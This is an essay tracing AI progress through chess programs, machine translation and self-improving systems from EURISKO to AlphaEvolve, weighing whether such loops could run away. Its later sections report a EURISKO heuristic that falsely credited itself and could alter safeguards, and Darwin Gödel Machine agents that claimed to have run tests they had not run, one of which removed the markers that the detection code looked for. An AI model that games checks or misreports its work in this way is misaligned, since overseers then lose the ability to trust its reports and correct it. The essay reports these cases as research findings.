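*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the number of positions they could examine per second. That number grew by an average of 38% a year, while ratings rose by 37.6 points a year. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a rating 242 points higher. The last column below converts the rating gain into the number of game points the faster program should score for each one the original scores.

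| Computing power | Rating gain | Points scored per point conceded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 242 | 4 |
| 100 | 484 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,694 | About 17,000 |

The last row is close to what happened. Moravec estimated that the number of move sequences machines could explore grew ten-millionfold, which at this rate accounts for about 1,700 of the 1,900 points.

The way programs search explains why the gains were so regular. If each extra ply takes six times as much work, ten times the computing power adds about 1.3 plies. Ken Thompson, who created Belle, played versions of it against each other and found that each extra ply was worth about 200 points. Together, these figures imply a gain of 257 points for a tenfold increase in computing power, very close to the 242 that Neil Thompson and his colleagues found in the historical record. But Belle's gains shrank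 beyond seven plies, so the agreement is partly a coincidence.

Neil Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess ratings to computing power, which probably understates the contribution of software. Hardware and software improved over the same decades, so programs on faster computers usually had better algorithms too, and a simple comparison of speed and rating attributes both gains to hardware. Regan describes an experiment in which a program on a smartphone easily beat a program ten years older running on hardware fifty times faster. By the 242-point rule, the faster hardware was worth about 410 points, so a decade of better software must have been worth more than that. Before 1997, hardware probably played the larger part. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes Deep Blue's algorithms as simple by today's standards and attributes its strength to computing power.

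Thorstad used this finding against Good. In results against a fixed opponent, however, a gain of 37.6 rating points a year multiplies the ratio in the last column by about 1.24 each year. That growth matches the r = 1 case of the growth equation, but it came from chipmakers producing faster chips and programmers writing better code. Neither group worked any faster because chess programs had become stronger, so the programs were not improving themselves, though an observer could have thought they were.

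### Why no runaway followed

A chess program takes in a position and produces a move. Even a perfect one could not design a chip, write a better search method or suggest an experiment, so success at chess gave researchers no new help with AI. Chess programs kept improving, as the runaway argument predicted, but this progress never led to a machine that could do AI research.

Much of Deep Blue's hardware was useful only for chess. Moravec (1998) estimated in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that its special chips handled chess moves as fast as a general-purpose computer running at three million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). For other work, Deep Blue had only about a thousand MIPS.

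The methods had become specialised long before the match. Schaeffer complained in 1991 that most work on chess programs was engineering, because making a move generator 10% faster brought quicker rewards than, say, studying how a program might learn. No competitive chess program used AI's standard languages or its methods of representing knowledge, which were too slow. Chess gave the rest of AI some useful search techniques, and David Wilkins, who also contributed to the paper by Levinson and colleagues, thought it had produced a great deal for a field with so little funding. But these techniques fell far short of the general principles of intelligence that the pioneers had hoped to find.

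Reaching the goal also reduced the incentive to spend. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of computers used for chess peaked around the Kasparov matches and then fell. Ratings kept rising on cheaper machines, and later programs such as AlphaZero taught themselves the game, but nobody had a reason to build a larger Deep Blue.

### Performance and competence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) argues that people expected more from chess because we infer wide competence from a single skill. If a stranger in a foreign city gives us sensible directions in our own language, we assume that they can also tell us how to pay for the bus. Such inferences usually work for people, because human abilities tend to come together, but Brooks argues that we also apply them to machines, where they fail. Deep Blue, for example, could not adapt to a small change in the rules, which a good human player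 can do.

Brooks gave another example from the image-labelling systems of 2017. A person who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old baby could play. Those systems could produce the same caption but could not answer either question. Brooks applied the same point to runaway AI, writing that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, so machines were a long way from improving their own code.

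His distinction explains the chess record well, but his examples are out of date. A single language model can now caption the photograph, answer the questions about Frisbees and explain the page of code. Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that such models were completing ever longer software tasks, and by 2026 the models were making Anthropic's engineers more productive. No chess program ever helped its makers this way. Deep Blue would have scored nothing on any test except chess, so an index of many benchmarks, such as Epoch AI's, would have been pointless for it.

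AI has solved open mathematical problems whose solutions were not in any training data. This is hard to reconcile with a reply Brooks could make, that language models are broad only because their training data are broad, and that they have learned thousands of narrow skills without any general competence. His warning still applies in a weaker form. A model's success at one difficult task is a less reliable guide to its other abilities than the same success would be in a person. For example, a model that programs well may still have poor judgement about which experiments to run.

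Computer chess did not lead to runaway intelligence, mainly because skill at chess was of no use in building better machines. That reason does not apply to language models, because they can write programs and programming is a large part of AI research.

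## Machine translation and the first-step fallacy, 1954 to the present

Chess programs reached their goal, though the work led to no other advances. Machine translation, another early research track, began with a public success but stalled far from its goal. This failure gave AI's critics their best-known objection to extrapolating from early progress. The first-step fallacy, as they called it, is the mistake of treating an early success as evidence that the same approach will reach the goal.

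### The demonstration of 1954

On 7 January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. Hutchins recounts in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that an operator who knew no Russian typed in more than sixty sentences, most of them about organic chemistry. The machine printed translations such as "The quality of coal is determined by calory content", and the story made the front pages.

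The program had a vocabulary of 250 items (word stems and endings), each with at most two English translations, and six rules that used numerical codes attached to the items. For example, Russian puts the two words of "major general" in the opposite order. A code on the second Russian word made the program check the first for a matching code. If it found one, it printed the pair in reverse order. Other rules chose between two translations by checking the codes of nearby words.

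Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, forecast that computers might be translating in important fields within five years, perhaps three. He also told reporters that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration had used one rule for about every 42 vocabulary items, a ratio that would require 480 rules for 20,000 words. Dostert was therefore assuming that, with the larger vocabulary, each rule would cover almost five times as many words as in the demonstration.

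He had little reason to assume this, because his colleague Paul Garvin, a linguist, had fitted the codes to the chosen sentences. One Russian verb in the vocabulary can mean "appears" or "constitutes". Garvin put one code on "Vladimir" to get "appears" in a sentence about Vladimir arriving late for work, and another on "compounds" to get "constitutes" in a sentence about the science of oxygen compounds, although the subject of that verb is "science". The sentences also contained no negatives, questions or subordinate clauses. Hutchins thinks that the program could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same few patterns, but that nobody could have extended it to general text.

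Dostert called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. The demonstration brought in money from the Central Intelligence Agency, which gave Georgetown about $400,000 over three years and later nearly $1.5 million. The enlarged team studied the program's coding for a few months and then abandoned it, so a line of progress drawn from the demonstration to Georgetown's later systems would connect different methods.

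### The box in the pen

In 1951 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel the world's first research post in machine translation. He toured the American research groups in 1958 and published his assessment in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). He estimated that the field had grown from the equivalent of three full-time researchers in 1952 to between 200 and 250. Early progress had convinced many of them that a working system was close. He wrote that they had solved many problems, but that these were the simplest ones and the few that remained were very hard.

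He gave his main argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. In its example, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or a child's playpen, and most languages have different words for the two, so a translator has to choose. Any competent reader of English picks the playpen without noticing the ambiguity.

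Grammar can't determine which kind of pen is meant, because both are nouns that fit the sentence. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that one could work out the meaning of any word by looking at enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only of intelligent readers, who know that a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen and small enough to fit in a playpen. No dictionary or grammar of the time contained such facts. He also gave a case where nearby words mislead. A program that connects "pen" with "inkstand" will correctly choose the writing instrument in "The pen was in the inkstand", but will wrongly choose it in "The inkstand was in the pen".

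When colleagues proposed giving the machine the missing knowledge, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel answered that it would need a universal encyclopaedia, which he considered hopeless. Even that would not be enough, because people infer most of what they know when they need it. Someone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. A program might be able to draw such inferences, but nobody had a serious proposal for making it draw the right ones at the right time.

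The example proves that a dictionary and a grammar are not enough. Bar-Hillel made the much stronger claim that no imaginable program could choose the right meaning of "pen" and that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable. His only support was that nobody knew how to do it. In the main survey he allowed for an exception, writing that he did not believe machines could consistently translate well unless they could learn, in a sophisticated sense of the word.

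Bar-Hillel's explanation of why researchers had misjudged the remaining work was stronger. Suppose that a twenty-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible English renderings, and that a program reduces them to about eighty by settling all but four words, each of which still has three possible translations. If we start from 32,768 renderings, the program has eliminated 99.8% of them but made fewer than nine of the fifteen yes-or-no choices needed to pick one, so it seems closer to finished than it is. The remaining choices are also the difficult ones. Bar-Hillel called this the "80% fallacy" because the last 20% of the work takes many times the effort of the first 80%, and he expected that a few per cent would never be achieved.

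He advised researchers to stop waiting for full automation and build systems in which a human editor corrects the machine's output. Bar-Hillel (1962) reported that some people in the field thought only a radical change of approach could end the impasse.

### The ALPAC report

In 1964, the government agencies funding most American machine translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise them. ALPAC (1966) concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was in immediate prospect. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown group still needed human editors to produce useful translations, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translations.

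The committee also had results from a test in which the American Institutes for Research gave readers the same Russian documents in human translation, raw machine translation and machine translation corrected by an editor. The table compares readers of the machine versions with readers of the human translations.

| Subject and version | Less accurate by | Slower by | Comprehension lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
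| Physics, raw | 10% | 21% | 29% |
| Physics, edited | 3% | 11% | 13% |
| Earth sciences, raw | 16% | 21% | 25% |
| Earth sciences, edited | 5% | 11% | 23% |

Raw output was usable but clearly worse, and editing did not close the gap. ALPAC printed samples from four recent systems, one of which often printed "on/in/at/to" instead of a single preposition. It placed them beside sentences from the Georgetown-IBM system, which were ten years older but more readable. A graph of these samples over time would have shown readability falling. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, objects that this compares a demonstration built for a few sentences with general systems working on unprepared text. He is right that the comparison was unfair to the later systems, but it also shows that the early result was little evidence of how well machines could translate general text.

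American government funding for translation projects declined gradually, although Muehlhauser quotes a standard textbook that says the report led to the cancellation of all of it. Nelson (1967) reported that the agencies had been reducing their spending for four or five years, and Hutchins notes that Georgetown received nothing after 1963, while projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas lasted into the 1970s. But substantial funding did not return for about twenty years, and the public came to think of machine translation as hopeless.

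Much of ALPAC's case against machine translation was economic, since the government already had more translators than it needed. The committee did not declare machine translation impossible, and it wanted research on language to continue. Its chairman, John Pierce, asked for projects of a reasonable size. He wrote that experiments with miniature models of language had been seriously deceptive, and that the real problems appeared only when the grammar, dictionary and collection of text exceeded a certain size.

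### The tree and the moon

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) extended the complaint to the whole of AI. He found the same pattern in game playing, problem solving and translation, where quick success on simple tasks gave way to diminishing returns. Translation was his clearest example. He thought work on pattern recognition had stalled without any easy successes at the start. A well-known AI anthology had defined progress as movement towards the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. Climbing does bring the man closer to the moon, but the tree soon ends, and skill at climbing doesn't help with the rest of the journey.

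Dreyfus later credited Bar-Hillel with the name "first-step fallacy". In 2012 Dreyfus was still using the argument, now against people who expected a technological singularity. He wrote that climbing a hill gives no assurance that one will reach the sky by carrying on. He saw no reason to think that research was getting closer to AI, or that AI was possible at all.

Dreyfus's comparison with the tree is only as good as his reasons for thinking that the tree ends. He argued that a digital computer needs its information in explicit, unambiguous pieces, and that people don't use language that way. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. The phrase has no exact definition, but listeners understand it well enough for the purpose at hand because they know what the speaker is trying to do.

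A programmer who wanted to reproduce this would have to specify which facts are relevant, and Dreyfus thought the list would never end. Someone betting on a horse normally considers its age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A program that tries to check every such possibility will never finish, but if it ignores them it will sometimes miss what an intelligent person would notice.

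His other reason applies especially to translation. A word's meaning depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings also depend on context. A program that must settle the meaning of every other word before it can settle any of them can't begin. People avoid this problem by leaving all the meanings somewhat vague and making them only as precise as they need to be. Dreyfus concluded that translation required an entirely different kind of computer. In his table of intelligent activities, the entry for programs that can translate a natural language is "None".

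Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote a furious reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He objected mainly that Dreyfus took the failure of one method as proof that no method could work. Dreyfus wrote, for instance, as if a computer could find an item in a long list only by checking the entries one at a time. Dreyfus also ignored the size of computers. Papert wrote that even if a task was beyond the machines of the 1950s, one could still ask whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do it.

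Papert added that Dreyfus had declared AI stagnant without saying how he measured progress. He argued that as a field matures, its researchers turn to specialised problems, and outsiders waiting for a finished machine may mistake this for stagnation. He noted that none of the engineers then developing supersonic airliners could have built a whole aeroplane alone. He also enjoyed reporting that a computer had beaten Dreyfus at chess while one of his papers was in press.

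The complaint about measurement is weaker for translation, because ALPAC did measure it and the results were poor. But Papert's main objection holds. The argument about the horse also proves too little, because a human gambler can't check for every allergy either. To translate as well as a person, a machine only needs to select relevant facts about as well as a person does.

### What happened next

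Rule-based translation stalled, as the critics had predicted, and by the mid-1970s most AI researchers had retreated from their early optimism. Rule-based systems still found users who preferred a rough translation right away to a good one later. Systran, which descended from the Georgetown work, was in service for decades. But adding more rules never brought these systems close to human quality on general text.

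The radical change came from programs that learned from examples, so nobody had to write a rule for each word. In the late 1980s researchers at IBM began to estimate translations from large numbers of sentence pairs, many from the debates of the Canadian parliament, which are published in English and French. Their program calculated how probable each candidate was as a translation of the original and as a sentence of the target language, then chose the one with the best combined score. Bar-Hillel had warned against relying too much on statistics and against letting a machine choose a translation merely because it was the most frequent. His warning was sound for simple word counts, but he underestimated how much a program could learn from probabilities that take context into account. These systems still looked at only a few words at a time, so they could easily mistranslate "pen" in Bar-Hillel's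 example.

Neural networks replaced statistical translation systems in the mid-2010s. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced a design called the transformer, which they tested mainly on translation. It represents each word as a list of numbers and repeatedly recalculates every list based on the other words. The meanings of all the words start out vague and become more definite together, so none has to be fixed first. This is close to how Dreyfus thought people escape the circle of needing the context to understand the words and the words to understand the context.

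Today's large language models use the same design and translate well without a special translation program. The Conference on Machine Translation runs the field's main annual comparison of systems, and in 2025 its organisers chose difficult texts because ordinary ones no longer separated the best systems. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, was in the leading group for most of the language pairs that human judges assessed. Results are still weaker for languages with little written material. Errors can also be hard to notice because, as Bar-Hillel warned, smooth wording can disguise an unreliable translation.

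Current models also choose the right meaning of "pen" in Bar-Hillel's sentence. The example is famous and must appear in their training data many times, so this alone would prove little, but they handle newly invented sentences of the same kind too. They learned enough about the sizes of boxes and playpens from ordinary text, without anyone compiling the encyclopaedia. Good translation does require knowledge of the world and machines that learn, as Bar-Hillel argued, but he was wrong to think it unattainable.

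Papert was right that other methods might succeed and that the size of computers mattered, although no amount of computing power would have turned the six rules of 1954 into a general translator. Dreyfus was partly right. He had quoted with approval Claude Shannon's suggestion that translation might need a computer that naturally worked with patterns and vague similarities, a description that fits neural networks fairly well. But neural networks run on digital computers, which Dreyfus had ruled out.

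Success at translation did not lead to runaway intelligence, for much the same reason as in chess. A translation program could not design a better one, and people invented each new method. The transformer came out of translation research and helped produce the language models that now assist AI researchers. Nobody could have inferred this from the 1954 demonstration, whose methods played no part in the transformer's development.

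### When progress is evidence

The first-step fallacy is a real fallacy, and the critics were right that the 1954 demonstration gave no reason to think more rules and a larger dictionary would lead to good translation. But when that method stalled in the 1960s, this was as poor a guide to the distant future as its early success had been. An unreliable first step does not show that the goal is out of reach, or even that the path is a dead end. Dreyfus came close to drawing that conclusion in 2012, when millions of people were already using statistical translation every day.

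Dostert's comparison with Kitty Hawk helps to show that both inferences lack a necessary premise about how the method works and what the goal requires. The Wright brothers' first flight covered 37 metres, and sixteen years later two airmen crossed the Atlantic without stopping, in a machine that flew on the same principles. But no improvement in propeller aircraft would have taken anyone to the moon, because wings and propellers need air. Aviation records were therefore good evidence of progress towards crossing the Atlantic, but no evidence of progress towards reaching the moon.

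Usually nobody in AI knows this well, so the way people test a system matters a great deal. Progress on a test is evidence of nearing a goal if the test samples the goal itself, including the hard cases, and the builders don't choose the sample. Bar-Hillel proposed such a test for one Georgetown group that claimed to have solved the translation of chemical texts. An outside body would choose a large, varied set of documents, and judges would compare the machine's output with a qualified translator's work. The comparisons of 2025 come close to meeting this standard, which the 1954 sentences would have failed.

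It is also a good sign if a method extends to new cases without new manual work for each one, as learned translation does and Garvin's codes did not. The remaining failures matter as much as the score. The trend may well continue if they resemble problems the method has already overcome. But if they need something the method lacks, as the box in the pen did in 1960, a score of 80% or even 99% is a poor guide to how much work is left. Even a measure that passes all these checks is evidence only about the goal it samples. Excellent translation scores show that machines are close to human translators, but a forecast that machines will take over AI research needs tests of AI research.

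## Programs built to improve themselves, from EURISKO to AlphaEvolve

Chess and translation programs improved only when people improved them. Other researchers tried to build programs that could use the results of one round to produce better results in the next. Such feedback loops have existed since the early 1980s, and several worked for a while.

### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, came to the idea through an earlier program called AM (Automated Mathematician), which he finished in 1976. AM started with 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, for combining concepts and judging which were interesting. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) describes how AM got from sets to numbers, then to arithmetic and prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries, it began to produce fewer good concepts. Their share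 of its new concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and it wasted time on ideas such as numbers that are both odd and even.

Lenat thought AM's heuristics, which were about sets, gave poor guidance once the program moved on to numbers. AM could invent new concepts but not new heuristics. His next program, EURISKO, stored heuristics in the same format as every other concept, so that heuristics could modify heuristics.

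The best-known test was Traveller, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the rulebooks and a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships. As Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983), the program then repeated these steps:

1. Design a variation on the current fleet that the rules allow.
2. Simulate a battle between the two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
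3. Compare the winner with the loser and frame several general rules, any of which would explain the result.
4. Check these rules against earlier battles, and design further fleets to decide between those that survive.
5. Use the best rules to guide the next design.

After some 10,000 battles and 1,300 hours of computing, EURISKO had a fleet of 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Its opponents at the 1981 national tournament typically had about twenty ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire destroyed fifteen of EURISKO's ships and five of its opponent's, leaving EURISKO with 81 ships against about fifteen. EURISKO won the tournament. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and it won again with fast ships that had no armour. They then told Lenat that they would end the tournaments if he entered and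 won a third time, so he withdrew.

Much of what EURISKO found was loopholes. For example, the rules said that a hit on a ship's crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Such loopholes were a good way to win the game, but people learned little about naval design from them.

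Each morning Lenat read the night's results, deleted heuristics he considered wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and the program 40%, adding that neither could have won alone. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS Win* argues that even 40% is probably too much for EURISKO, which may have been a tool for running simulations that Lenat would have found tedious by hand. Lenat did write, however, that the program came up with all the innovative designs. He never reported a run without his selection, so we can't tell how much progress the program would have made without it.

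Some of EURISKO's discoveries helped it with later work. One heuristic from 1981 recommended choices that were nearly but not quite extreme, and it helped EURISKO design a fleet quickly under the new rules. The results in mathematics were weaker. In 500 hours, EURISKO produced about a thousand new concepts, of which 200 were interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics, but none of these was a powerful rule specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat also let EURISKO modify its own control code, but every change it made there caused bugs.

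One new heuristic reached a rating of 999, just below the maximum of 1,000, and at first Lenat could not see why. Whenever other heuristics produced valuable conjectures, it added its own name to the list of discoverers. Because the heuristics could alter any safeguard he wrote, he finally had to set aside a small part of the code that they could not change.

### Why EURISKO stalled

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), concluded that a discovery program depends heavily on how it represents its concepts. AM defined each concept with a short piece of code in Lisp, a programming language with close ties to mathematics. A small change to a definition often gave another sensible concept. For instance, replacing "set" with "list" in the definition of a set of sets gives a list of lists. AM was in effect exploring short Lisp programs, a surprising number of which happened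 to be useful mathematics.

Changing definitions stopped producing useful results as they grew from a couple of lines to half a page. Heuristics were harder to change from the start, because many took up more than a page of code and almost any change broke them. Over six years Lenat split them into small labelled parts, which reduced the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce useful heuristics. But about one new kind of part was needed for every seven new heuristics. EURISKO could sometimes suggest these parts itself, though Lenat devised most of the notation that made its self-improvement possible.

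Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987) identified another requirement, that a program must be able to use its output as input for the next round. AM failed to meet this requirement in its most impressive discovery, that of numbers. One of its rules replaced every item in a list with the same symbol, which made all lists of the same length identical. Lenat recognised the results as numbers and named them that. But in AM they were still rows of identical symbols, with no internal structure for the rule to work on, so the rule was not useful again after its first run.

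EURISKO also needed a person to enter many concepts for each new subject. According to LessWrong, this led Lenat to start Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich complained that nobody had done the follow-up experiments needed to find out why AM succeeded and failed. Such experiments may now be possible for EURISKO. *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that the code turned up in public archives after Lenat's death in 2023, and that someone has since got it running with almost no changes.

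### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that improved in a loop without anyone having to pick out the good results. It learned the board game Go by playing against itself, starting with random moves. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. For each move, a search uses these outputs to explore 1,600 simulated continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the network to imitate the search. The improved network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to imitate.

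Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the quantity that training reduces:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the network's forecast v with the actual result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The second compares the network's move probabilities p with the probabilities π produced by the search. The last penalizes large values of the network's parameters θ, and c sets the strength of that penalty.

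Progress was very fast at first. The training times in the table come from Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* and Tom's Hardware's *AlphaGo Zero Learns To Play Go From Scratch With No Human Data*. The ratings come from *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), except AlphaGo Master's, which comes from DeepMind (2017). The first two rows come from a three-day run with a smaller network, and the others from a forty-day run.

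| Training time | Level | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Human amateur | Not given |
| 36 hours | AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| 21 days | AlphaGo Master, which beat the world number one Ke Jie | About 4,800 |
| 40 days | Final version | 5,185 |

Between 36 hours and 21 days, the rating rose by roughly 54 points a day. Over the last 19 days, it rose by about 20 a day. The odds of beating a fixed opponent were still growing, but at a falling percentage rate, unlike those of chess programs.

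AlphaZero, the successor, applied one method to three games. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after 4 hours, the shogi (Japanese chess) program Elmo in under 2 hours, and the Go program AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours. These times are short partly because 5,000 specialised chips generated games in parallel. Four hours on that many chips equals more than two years on one.

In 100 chess games at one minute per move, AlphaZero beat Stockfish 28 times, drew 72 and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions per second against Stockfish's 70 million. By the Elo formula, this is a lead of about 100 points. In shogi, its 90 wins, 2 draws and 8 losses against Elmo imply a lead of about 400. AlphaZero may have learned chess as well as shogi despite the smaller lead. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the ratings of strong chess players, and if perfect play leads to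 a draw, as most experts believe, no amount of skill can beat an opponent who makes no mistakes.

The loop slows down as the network gets better at predicting the search. The network learns which moves to favor from the difference between its own move probabilities and those the search produces, and that difference shrinks as its predictions improve. The network's size also limits how much it can store, which is one reason DeepMind used a larger network for the forty-day run.

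AlphaZero never improved its way of learning, because nothing in the loop could change the formula, the network design or the search procedure. Skill at Go doesn't help in choosing any of these. People improved them between systems. In AlphaGo Zero, for example, a new network replaced the old one only after winning 55% of their test games. AlphaZero's designers dropped this step and updated a single network continuously. AlphaZero then beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

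Self-play with constant hardware and no human help is close to a small version of Cunningham and colleagues' test for a runaway. The feedback was strong enough to take AlphaGo Zero from random moves to superhuman play, but r, in the growth equation from Good's case, ended up below 1.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Self-play improved a skill that was useless for building AI. Later self-improvement loops worked on computer code, which seems more promising because AI systems are made of code.

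Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary code that gives the model its tools, instructions and working routine. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change will help. Such proofs are almost never available, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tries the change and measures the result.

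The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of all the working agents it has produced. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. A language model reads the records of tasks the parent failed and suggests an improvement, and the parent edits its own code to implement it. The new agent then attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive if it still works. Keeping weaker agents matters because some of them are ancestors of the best ones.

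After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its test tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, up from 20% at the start. On another benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes were practical, such as viewing selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, or writing several solutions and choosing the best.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether improved agents were better at making further improvements. In a comparison run, the original agent made all the changes, so better agents could not help build their successors, and the best score was about 39%. Feedback from better agents therefore accounts for about 11 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench, but the comparison used very few runs, each costing about $22,000.

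The language model itself never changed, which limited what the loop could achieve. A better scaffold helps a model use the ability it has but can't add much to it. Within a year, newer models solved more than 70% of the tasks on SWE-bench's own leaderboard with little more than access to a command line. Replacing the model improved results more than anything the loop had found, and it made much of the scaffold unnecessary.

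EURISKO's cheating problem also came back. Agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they had not run. When the researchers set the loop to reduce these false claims, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detection code looked for.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves algorithms rather than the agent that writes them. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores any replacement. Google's Gemini models suggest edits, the scoring program tests them, and the best programs go into a database. The next request to Gemini includes some of these as examples, so good solutions to a problem help produce better solutions to the same problem.

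AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. It also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. The most important result here was a 23% speedup of a kernel, a small piece of code that runs a basic operation on a chip. The kernel was used in training Gemini, and the speedup shortened Gemini's training time by 1%.

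This created a feedback loop, because Gemini helped speed up the training of future Gemini models, which could then power AlphaEvolve. But the feedback was weak. If every round cut training time by another 1%, ten rounds would make training only about 11% faster, and each round would involve training a new model. DeepMind called the gains moderate and said the cycle took months. Finding another 1% also becomes less likely as the code approaches the limits of the chip.

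Ord lists several earlier cases in which AI improved a component of AI research, including a 2016 system that learned how to train neural networks and a matrix multiplication algorithm that an AI system found in 2022. He also mentions a 2026 experiment by Andrej Karpathy, who let a coding agent edit the training program for a small language model. The agent made a change, trained the model for five minutes and kept the change if the model predicted text better. In about two days it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together, these cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The 11% gain is impressive because Karpathy had already tuned the program by hand. But the experiment did not improve the agent's own model, which was a different and much larger one.

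Other work from 2026 changed parts of the system that earlier loops had kept fixed. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2026) trained the language model itself while it searched for a solution. With a freely available model and a few hundred dollars per problem, they produced chip code that ran up to twice as fast as the previous best. However, the training specialises the model in a single problem, so work on the next problem starts again from the original model.

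*Hyperagents* (2026), a sequel to the Darwin Gödel Machine, let the agents rewrite the procedure that produces new agents. The agents added a memory of earlier attempts and a way to track performance, and these additions helped with other kinds of task and accumulated across runs. Of these systems, this one is the closest to what Lenat wanted from EURISKO, because the method of improvement also improved, although the underlying language model stayed the same.

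### Comparing the loops

| System | What improves | Who or what judges success | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Fleet designs and heuristics | Simulated battles and Lenat | Most of the notation, hand-entered concepts |
| AlphaZero | Skill at one game | The rules of the game | Learning method, network design, search |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent's scaffold | Programming benchmarks | Language model, procedure for choosing parents |
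| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms and chip code | Scoring programs written by people | Language model during a run, choice of problems |

All of these loops had a quick and fairly reliable way to judge results, and could not have succeeded without it. Lenat thought that automated discovery needed a subject in which the program could run or simulate its own experiments. He also warned that a program can't learn more from a simulator than the simulator's makers put in, so a program trained on a simulation of Newton's physics might rediscover Newton's laws but would never arrive at Einstein's. A loop that improves benchmark scores is similarly limited by what the benchmark measures.

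One reading of the plateaus is that such loops fade by nature. The easiest improvements come first, and later ones are rarer or smaller. AM's falling success rate and AlphaGo Zero's slowing gains both fit this pattern. Ord points out that exponential growth is often only the early part of an S-shaped curve. The simplest equation for such a curve is

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where A is capability and k sets the pace. While A is small the second term hardly matters and growth looks exponential, but it brings growth to a halt as A approaches the ceiling K.

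The other reading is that K depends on which parts of the system the designers kept fixed. The evidence for this is fairly good, because progress often resumed when somebody changed one of those parts. Lenat's new notation made useful changes to heuristics possible again, and coding agents with a new language model scored well above the Darwin Gödel Machine's best result. A system that could change all of these parts itself might raise its own ceiling each time it got close.

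But people made those changes over years of work, so the examples don't show that a machine could have made them. They also don't show that the next ceiling would be as far away as the last. The two readings are compatible, since each component could have diminishing returns while a loop that covered all of them kept going much longer. Whether the loop would accelerate depends on how much each change helps find the next. The Darwin Gödel Machine is the only system here for which anyone separated that effect from the rest of the gain.

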